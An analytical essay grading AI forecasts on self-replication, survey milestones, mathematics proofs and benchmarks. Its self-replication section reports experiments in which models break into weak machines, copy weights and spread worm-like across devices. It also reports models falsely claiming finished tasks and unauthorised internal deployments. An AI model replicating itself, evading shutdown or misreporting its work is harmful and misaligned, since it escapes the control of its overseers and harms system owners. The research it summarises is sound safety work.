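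Larger groups of experts have mostly not made forecasts about self-replication. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave of LEAP, whose listed topics include catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic backsliding and government restrictions on releasing models, but not self-replication. The Forecasting Research Institute did cover it in an earlier project that brought together people worried about AI risk and sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the strongest "cruxes" due to resolve by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but expected to change their minds if they saw real demonstrations.

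The wording of the crux therefore matters. "Avoiding shutdown" could mean keeping spare copies with several cloud companies, or it could mean hiding inside well-defended private data centres. A competent administrator might manage the first in a week. If AI did only that, the worried group could say the crux was settled, and the sceptics could fairly reply that they had meant something harder.

The Rogue Replication Timeline, one of a few bolder forecasts, is another author's variation on *AI 2027*. In it, self-replicating AIs emerge in mid-2026 and grow to about 100,000 instances by November. The scenario has no stated probability, so it can't be scored like the Metaculus questions, but nothing on that scale had come to light by early December 2026.

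### Copying to a machine the AI has been given

Researchers at Fudan University ran the best-known experiments on the easiest kind of replication. They gave an AI agent access to the target machine and counted a trial as a success if the agent, without human help, produced a separate, working copy of itself that kept running. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, succeeded in 70% of trials, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

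The Fudan team presented its early results as the crossing of a "red line", which critics thought absurd. The agent had mostly copied files, started programs and checked for errors, with some of the scripts already written for it, and computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. The critics were right that the result showed little about danger, because the test left out the hard parts of escaping human control. But the experiment did show that, by spring 2025, a freely available model could copy itself to a machine it had been given.

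In October 2025, people who were still forecasting that the first "capable" model would arrive in May 2026 either hadn't heard of the Fudan work or didn't think it counted. The second is more likely, since anyone who sought out such an obscure question had probably heard of the work.

Other experiments have tested whether models try to replicate. Air and colleagues cite one in which more than half of the language models tested did so when they controlled a cluster of computers and faced operational pressure, such as a heavy workload. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. The two findings are compatible, because an agent responsible for keeping a service running has an ordinary reason to start more copies of it.

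### Getting hold of a machine

In 2025 AISI used *RepliBench* to test seven leading models on the separate skills an AI would need to replicate itself in the real world. The benchmark has 65 tasks in 20 families, covering how an AI might obtain its weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines and stay there. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of them when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted.

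Those scores are "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a score above 50% requires only

$$p > 1 - 0.5^{1/10} \approx 6.7\%$$

An agent that had to complete four such steps in a row, each on the first try, would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts. If it could recognise a failed step and try again up to ten times, it would succeed about 6% of the time. Its chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether it notices its own mistakes, which separate tests of each skill don't measure.

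The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They never passed an identity check with a forged document, and they struggled to extract weights protected by realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running. AISI designed the benchmark to support the conclusion that a model which can't do all of these things probably can't replicate by itself. The benchmark isn't meant to show that a model which passes every task could combine them.

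Air and colleagues report that AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Their own experiment, published by Palisade Research in May 2026, tested replication from start to finish. The agent had to break into a second machine through a deliberately weak web application, copy a model and its software there, and start the model. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Qwen models copied themselves, while Claude and GPT models, whose weights are private, copied a Qwen model.

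| Model doing the work | Logged in to the target | Got a copy running |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 45 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 31 of 47 | 9 of 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 |

Claude Opus 4 broke in every time but usually failed to transfer the files and start the copy. Breaking in wasn't the obstacle for the other Claude models or GPT-5 either. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, completed the whole sequence in 81% of runs, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did so in 33%.

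These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which is sensible for measuring ability. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it completed only 15% of the total. Refusals offer little protection with open models, because anyone can remove them with further training.

The result for GPT-5 fits the 1.8% forecast. METR had assessed the model around its release and judged it unlikely to be able to acquire computing resources and keep them while people tried to shut it down. METR relied mainly on software tasks, and GPT-5 completed about half of those that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours. On that finding, the Metaculus question should resolve as "no", which gives the 1.8% forecast a Brier score of 0.0003. A 10% forecast would have scored 0.01. Both scores are good, so the question barely distinguishes between the two forecasts. Zero successes in 47 attempts is consistent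 with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

For the other Metaculus question, the three forecasters' date was 13 May 2026, and Palisade published on 7 May. If a "capable" model is one that can break into a weakly protected machine and run its own copy there, the forecast was nearly exact. If the model must also find its own targets and resist removal, the forecast was too early. Either way, the date is weak evidence of insight, because it had been in November when there were only two forecasters.

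### Spreading from device to device

A copy is more worrying if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues set up four machines with different cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. It broke into the second machine and launched a copy there, which then attacked the third. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours 41 minutes. That run shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one succeeds. In the team's laboratory version, the larger Qwen model completed the second link in 9% of runs and the third in 6%.

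Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an AI worm that devises attacks for each new target by running open models on the machines it has reached. It spread through a network of Linux, Windows and smart-home devices. Owners can stop a conventional worm by fixing the known flaws it relies on, but this works less well against a worm that looks for new ones.

The newest of these tests used cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported on models that could run on household devices. They spread a 26-billion-parameter model over 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 43 minutes for a 1,000-token response.

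In a separate test, the researchers planted a worm in a simulated network of eight Android devices. Using GLM-5.2, a much larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 40% to 95%. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them, so no model small enough to run on the television boxes got the worm to all eight devices.

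Zhou and Freeman also forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and small replicators "may be possible soon after". The first prediction is about a score on a simplified test, so anyone with the test can soon check it. The second is about the real world, has no date, and depends on much besides the trend.

Whether small models can already replicate themselves depends on the test. Qwen3.6-27B is about the same size as the model on the television boxes, and in Palisade's experiment it produced a working copy of itself a third of the time. But it had only one target, which had a powerful data-centre processor. A forecaster asked when "a small model" will replicate would need to know which of these tests counts.

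Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports objections from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system. Kurtzer wrote that "The experiment was engineered to succeed", pointing out that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no password. The missing password is the strongest objection. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the researchers themselves treat the results as an upper bound for that reason and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The instructions matter less because a criminal would give the same ones, though they do mean the experiment can't show what AI would do unprompted.

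Saxton tried a far smaller model, with one billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls his house lights. It tried to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist. Many household devices could run nothing larger, so a worm that depended on them would have to spread using models this small or smaller.

### Why a prepared test can't settle the matter

Spreading depends on the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. Call this *R*. If *m* is the number of machines a copy tries, *f* the fraction of them that could run it, and *p* its chance of success on a suitable machine, then

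$$R = m \times f \times p$$

The population tends to grow if *R* is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. Palisade's experiment measured *p* for an easy target. The team supplied the target's address and made sure it had a suitable processor, which effectively set *f* to 1.

Air and colleagues say that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. One attempt an hour for ten days makes about 240 attempts. With Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, *R* exceeds 1 if more than about one in 80 of the machines tried is suitable. But few machines on the internet have the right processors, and fewer still also have an obvious weakness and an easily accessible password, as Palisade's targets did. Real defences would also lower *p*. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test it.

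Neither success nor failure in the laboratory therefore establishes *R*. Palisade's unsuccessful runs often ended because the agent ran out of working memory or a file transfer timed out, which better supporting software might fix. In RepliBench, some models refused to continue after identifying the environment as a simulation, while others reported finishing tasks they had never begun. A model that fails against every target in a test might still succeed against one badly protected machine among the millions on the internet.

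A population that is dying out can still make news. When *R* is below 1, a single release produces on average

$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

infected machines in total, including the first. That is 10 machines for an *R* of 0.9 and 50 for an *R* of 0.98. Manifold's threshold of 50 devices is therefore well short of proof that an AI can keep spreading. If *R* is above 1, the threshold could fall quickly. Anthropic's researchers expect a household worm to double every few days, and at three days per doubling it would go from one device to 50 in about 17 days.

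Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory, mostly by accident. In July 2026, Axios (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*) reported that Claude models had entered real companies' systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environments connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. They did not replicate, but the incidents show that at least the break-in step of replication can work against systems that were not built as test targets. A replicating AI might not need to leave its developer's computers. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, describes a METR report that found AI models able to run small unauthorised deployments inside AI companies, and he presents these as a practical security problem. Such a deployment would already have suitable hardware, though the company could switch it all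 off.

Forecast questions that depend on official findings may become harder to resolve. Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds, as Air and colleagues describe. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases. Both companies now have less reason to test for replication and publish the results, while measured success rates are rising. The 50-device question is less affected, because security firms would investigate such a worm regardless of AI companies' policies.

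## The other surveyed tasks: mathematics, language, games and robots

AI Impacts has asked researchers about 32 of ESPAI's 39 tasks in nearly the same words since 2016. These tasks range from translating text to folding laundry, and the forecast dates for many of them have now passed. The answers show how researchers' forecasts changed between surveys and how accurate they were.

### How the forecast dates moved

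Between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, the 50% date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. Grace and colleagues report an average shift of one year earlier, which looks modest given that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that time.

Forecasts changed much more for some tasks than for others. Among respondents who were asked for dates, with the most extreme answers excluded, the average predicted wait fell by about six years for an AI-written bestseller and by five for good answers to questions that have no settled answer. Seven tasks, including these two, had changes that were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. The predicted wait for publishable mathematical theorems hardly changed.

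But when Grace and colleagues compared dates for 18 of the tasks over a longer period, starting in 2016, they found that 15 had moved later. The three exceptions were publishable theorems, the Putnam mathematics competition and the bestseller, which researchers in 2016 had all put more than 30 years away.

The 2019 survey doesn't fit neatly between these results. Zhang and colleagues found earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 tasks, including the Putnam (by 29 years) and publishable theorems (by 12 years). They asked when AI would achieve each task *and make it public*, a harder condition than in 2016, so the change of wording can't explain the earlier dates. But each task drew only about 36 answers, and whether the differences were significant depended on the statistical test used.

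A date that moves later isn't always the correction of a mistake. If *F* is a forecaster's curve and AI hasn't reached the milestone after *s* years, the forecaster should discard the part of the curve that has passed:

$$P(T \leq t \mid T > s) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}$$

Suppose a researcher in 2016 gave robots a 50% chance of being able to fold laundry by 2022, and by 2022 had learned only that no robot could do it yet. On a gamma curve with a shape (*k*) of 1, the 50% date moves six years, to 2028. With a shape of 2, it moves 3.6 years.

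In his 2023 *Asterisk* article *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander calculated that the median task's date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. He treats this as halfway between a perfect forecast, whose date moves only with new information, and a habit of always predicting that a task is the same number of years away. But learning that a task remains undone is new information, and the formula gives a shift of about three years for many of the unfinished tasks.

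The formula doesn't justify a later date for a task that AI has already done. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker. The 2022 respondents still gave 2027 as the date for AI playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, eight years later than the date the 2016 respondents gave.

Changes in forecasts between surveys therefore give only limited evidence about accuracy. The forecast date for the Putnam task fell from about 2050 to 2027, so at least one of the two forecasts must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which until the outcome is known.

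### The 2023 grading

Alexander judged the 2016 survey "just right". By his count, the researchers had forecast six milestones too early and six too late. He was much harsher about the 2022 survey, because AI had achieved nine of its milestones by 2023, all of them before the dates by which researchers had forecast a 50% chance of success.

That last comparison could not have shown any forecast to be too early in 2023, because the earliest 50% date in Alexander's list for the 2022 survey is 2024. A better sign of poor calibration is that eight of the nine milestones came before their 10% dates. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have done so.

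Some of the eight milestones, including the poker milestone and writing simple Python code, had already been met when the survey went out. Respondents may have assumed that the survey asked only about milestones that hadn't been met. But ChatGPT met five more within four months of the survey's close, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

The praise for the 2016 survey depends partly on how one calculates the forecast dates. For high-school history essays, Alexander gives 2023 as both the forecast and the outcome. But the averaged curve in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports the same survey, reaches 50% after 9.6 years, in early 2026. For poker, Alexander gives 2019, the published curve gives early 2020, and Zhang and colleagues' method gives mid-2021. The gap is much wider for beating professional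 testers at every Atari game, where the published curve gives 2025 and Zhang and colleagues' method gives late 2033.

Judges also disagree about whether a milestone has been met. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 system. Alexander still listed it as unmet three years later.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a separate grading done five and a half years after the survey, concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

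### Six tasks, brought up to 2026

Alexander's verdicts on Python code and school essays still stand, but the other tasks need later evidence.

To meet the translation milestone, a system only has to translate as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but has no training as a translator. In the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation contest, human judges rated some systems as good as or better than professional translators in several language pairs. The milestone covers most types of text and most popular languages, so 2024 is an approximate date for meeting it.

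The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year by then, which weakens the result a little. After the events of autumn 2026, though, hardly anyone would dispute that AI can match the best students.

A two-legged robot from the electronics company Honor reached the running milestone in April 2026, when it finished Beijing's half-marathon for robots in less time than the human world record, according to the organisers.

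| Task | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2022 survey | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 | Alexander |
| School history essay | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 | Alexander |
| Translation at amateur level | 2024 | 2027 | About 2024 | WMT judges |
| Putnam competition | 2050 | 2027 | 2025 | DeepSeek |
| Five-kilometre race on two legs | 2028 | 2032 | 2026 | Race organisers |
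| Folding laundry | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023, now open | Alexander |

The 2016 dates come from the published averaged curves and the 2022 dates from Alexander's list, so a difference of a year or two between the columns means little. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on translation, but their dates were too early for laundry and too late for the other four tasks. Those surveyed in 2022 had six more years of evidence, but their dates were too late for all five tasks whose outcome is known.

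The clearest examples of forecasts that were too early are in games. In 2016, researchers expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2019, but it still hadn't in 2023. They expected it to beat the best StarCraft 2 players by 2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached the game's highest league in 2019, but it read data from the game, while the milestone requires AI to play from the screen image. DeepMind then moved on to other work.

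These misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because leading labs have little to gain from building an AI that plays Angry Birds. A lab that tried might well have beaten the best players by 2023.

### Mathematics

Forecasts for solving long-unsolved mathematical problems had the largest error of any task on the list. AI Impacts added that task in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute later asked its LEAP panel a similar question.

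| When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Publishable theorems | 50% by about 2060 |
| October 2023 | Publishable theorems | 50% by about 2045 |
| October 2023 | A long-unsolved problem | 50% by about 2050 |
| December 2024 | A long-unsolved problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| August–September 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

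In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports the date forecast in December 2024, which was four years later than the date forecast in 2023, although models had become much better at competition problems in between.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports the median expert's forecast of 60%, and the news site Aigazine gives the figure for 2030. Todd estimated 7% by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict rapid success, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

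The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solutions can break down, with speeds becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A breakdown of this kind counts under the official statement of the problem. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

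They built on human research done before those 88 hours, as Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 open problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it produced solutions or progress on about 9% of them. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question since 2002 about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

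Mathematicians were as surprised as forecasters. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses over the next few days. Tim Santens had regarded one of the results, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique from his own papers in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

**The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026.** The full hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved six weeks later. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) credits the proof of 20 November to Alpöge working with internal Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach and has said that Claude pulled far ahead towards the end.

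### Which questions these proofs answer

ESPAI's task starts with a list of long-standing unsolved problems, and the AI must solve one "without more input from humans". LEAP's question accepts substantial assistance but covers only the Millennium Prize problems. Each result therefore fits the two questions differently:

| Result | What people contributed | ESPAI's task | LEAP's question |
|---|---|---|---|
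| Navier–Stokes | Earlier research, and perhaps the method | Probably met | Met |
| October's solutions | The problems and usually one prompt | Met | Not a Millennium Prize problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | Guidance during the work | Not met on a strict reading | Met |

October's release best matches ESPAI's wording, although the other two problems are more famous. OpenAI supplied a list of problems, and the model worked alone and solved far more than one. Using Sauer's technique doesn't count against it, since the task doesn't forbid published ideas and human mathematicians rely on them too.

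The dispute over Navier–Stokes matters more for ESPAI than for LEAP. If someone at OpenAI told the agents which method to try, the agents had more help than a list of problems. For LEAP, it doesn't matter who thought of the method, because AI gave at least substantial help. The same question arises for the Riemann hypothesis. Formal recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute could take years, so anyone who waits for the prize money will resolve the forecast question late.

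On ESPAI's question, the 2023 forecast was about 24 years too late and the 2024 forecast about 28. Even on a generous reading, the largest error among the software and research tasks was about 17 years.

A 50% date of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early success: about 4% between December 2024 and September 2026, on the simplest gamma curve. The LEAP experts' forecast implies a similar chance. If the median expert's 20% is spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030, about 4% falls in the first year, which is when OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes.

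The panel's 60% probability for 2040 has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but its 20% for 2030 scores 0.64 and Todd's 7% scores 0.86. Many of the experts evidently believed that AI would do this, but not soon.

Publishable theorems are a harder case than the famous problems, which is the opposite of what researchers expected. The AI must generate the theorems itself and prove them "routinely and autonomously". October's output was routine, but people had posed the problems. Generating new theorems is easy, but generating ones that a leading journal would publish is hard, and a model that answers other people's questions hasn't shown that it can do this. On a strict reading, the milestone has not been met, although a date of 2045 now looks far too late.

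Mathematicians had long used the Millennium Prize problems as a stock example of something AI wouldn't do for a very long time. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved one. A respondent who saw the problems this way may have chosen a date that meant "almost never" without thinking much about what a proof requires.

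### Laundry, running and house wiring

In 2023, researchers expected a robot to wire a new house by about 2040 and AI to solve a famous mathematical problem a decade later. AI has since solved two Millennium Prize problems, and no robot is known to have wired a house, so the researchers had the order wrong even if the 2040 date proves right.

Progress on physical tasks hasn't always been slow, though. Honor's robot ran the half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, whereas the winning robot in 2025 had needed 2 hours and 40 minutes. Honor's robot averaged just under 12 minutes for each five kilometres, and the men's world record for five kilometres on the road is 12 minutes and 49 seconds. A strict judge might require a five-kilometre race against elite runners, but the robot beat the record pace over more than four times the distance.

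The survey's dates of 2028 and 2032 turned out to be two and six years too late, though a year earlier they would have looked optimistic. The milestone is also narrow. Engineers can design a machine only for running, and it repeats nearly the same movement thousands of times on a course they know in advance.

Laundry is much less regular, because cloth changes shape whenever a robot touches it. Since 2024, robots using software from the company Physical Intelligence have taken clothes out of a dryer and folded them, though slowly. The milestone requires both the quality and the speed of the median clothing-shop employee. The 2016 survey's forecast of 2022 was too early, but the 2022 survey's forecast of 2027 could still prove right.

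The 2016 curve for assembling any Lego set from its instructions reached 50% in late 2024, and the 2022 respondents said 2027. In 2023, Alexander found no robot that could do it. As with Angry Birds, the lack of a demonstration may mean only that no well-funded lab has tried.

House wiring will be the hardest of these to judge early. The robot must run cable through walls and make safe connections in a building it has never seen, with only the information an electrician would receive. It has to install the circuits, so it would not be enough to design them, which an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably do. The forecast still has more than thirteen years to run. If a robot wired one purpose-built show home, that would raise the same question as the payment website about whether a single success is enough.

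## Tournaments and panels scored against benchmark results

A benchmark score is much harder to dispute than a claim that AI can wire a house. Forecasters predicted benchmark scores in the XPT in 2022, on LEAP's panel from 2025 and in AI Digest's survey about 2025, and many of the results are now known.

### Four AI tests in the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests meant for people or for language models. Three of these were about scores on benchmarks: MATH, a set of free-response problems from mathematics contests; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from secondary-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions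 about long passages of text. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students.

AI did better on all four than either group had thought likely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given the results AI reached a probability of 21.4% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY, while the superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

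The experts gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, these ratios come to about 65, so if the tests were independent, someone who initially trusted both groups equally on AI should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models raised the scores on all four tests, and if the results count as a single piece of evidence, the odds are only between two and four to one.

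Participants in the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, could have known that forecasts for two of these benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tended to be too low. Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote *AI forecasting two years in*, had earlier commissioned forecasts for both from the platform Hypermind. When he evaluated them after a year, in mid-2022, the true scores were far into the upper tail of what the forecasters had expected.

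The superforecasters predicted less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, and were less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

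The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on these AI tests, but across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

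Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict both well. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

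The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Neither the worried nor the unworried had proved to be better forecasters, so the results don't settle the dispute over extinction. The 38 questions were a weak test, because most had nothing to do with AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may say little about anyone's judgment of a catastrophe. The four AI results were too few and too closely related to rank 169 people.

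Other XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

Some of LEAP's forecasts are already settled, even though the first date only from 2025 and many are for 2030. In these cases, AI has already passed the forecast score, and a record can't later fall.

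FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Many of the problems would take a doctoral student days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, which was already higher than roughly three-quarters of the experts had expected by 2030.

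Todd was on the panel and was more optimistic than most. His forecast of 97% for 2030 looks sound, but he forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, and AI passed that level within months of his forecast.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on competitive programming problems. In a LEAP survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hardest tier to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed.

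This result is less dramatic because the test was small. One reader of the results pointed out that the hard tier had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems. With five successes in 15, the model's true success rate on problems of this kind could be from about 12% to 62%. The same reader noted that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to those AI had already solved.

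Todd gives a different figure for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. The platform changes its problems regularly, so the two figures may come from different sets of problems. Both are well above the median expert's forecast for 2026, but not above everyone's forecasts, since a quarter of the superforecasters had a central forecast of at least 60% for 2030.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon are more recent. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest horizon so far was 1.5 hours, LEAP asked for the longest that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

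On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and was within 25 minutes of the other two forecasts. The record had just doubled, and it would need to rise by only about another 10% by the end of the year to match the experts' median exactly. The final value won't be settled until 31 December. Todd's own forecast is 6 hours, and in October he thought it was on track.

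The panel also forecast when AI would manage tasks of at least eight hours, a question that is also still open. Getting there from 3.1 hours would take a little under one and a half doublings. Superforecasters gave an earlier median date than experts, whereas in the XPT experts gave the earlier dates.

### Work hours and revenue

Real-world use of AI is harder to measure than a test score. LEAP asks forecasters what share of working hours in the United States will involve help from generative AI. A survey-based study by the St. Louis Fed, or a similar one chosen by a panel of experts, will determine the answer.

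The median expert expected AI to assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to the market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. The median member of the public expected 10% in 2030. Todd puts the actual share at the end of 2025 at 5.7% and considers the experts' forecast for that year too low.

I think that verdict is less certain than it looks. The organisers had shown the panel a starting figure of 2%, so an expert who said 4% was predicting that use would double. The economists behind the study later revised their estimates, and LEAP now gives 4.1% for November 2024, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. If 4.1% is right, the share rose by about 40% over the following year, to 5.7%, and the experts overestimated growth even though their forecasts of the level were too low. The 5.7% is also within the range for November 2024, so use may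 hardly have grown at all.

Revenue has less uncertainty of this kind. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies as a group may be too high.

Most of LEAP's other forecasts about adoption remain open. The median expert expects that by 2030 AI will use 7% of American electricity and self-driving cars will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. A high score settled the FrontierMath forecast early, but no early result can settle these, because a share can fall as well as rise.

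### AI Digest's survey about 2025

AI Digest's 421 respondents came mostly from its newsletter and its followers on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI's respondents did, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. This group was probably more likely than any other to overestimate AI progress over one year.

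Five of the questions were about scores at the end of 2025 on the benchmarks RE-Bench, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from Python projects on GitHub. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld tests everyday computer work such as adding page numbers to a document.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. AI scored about 13 percentage points higher than forecast on OSWorld, about 20 points higher on Cybench, and 7 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the Cybench error came from the questionnaire, which gave 35% as the best score so far. AI Digest later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

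The survey's nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so o3 beat it a year early. After the announcement, the median was about ten points too high.

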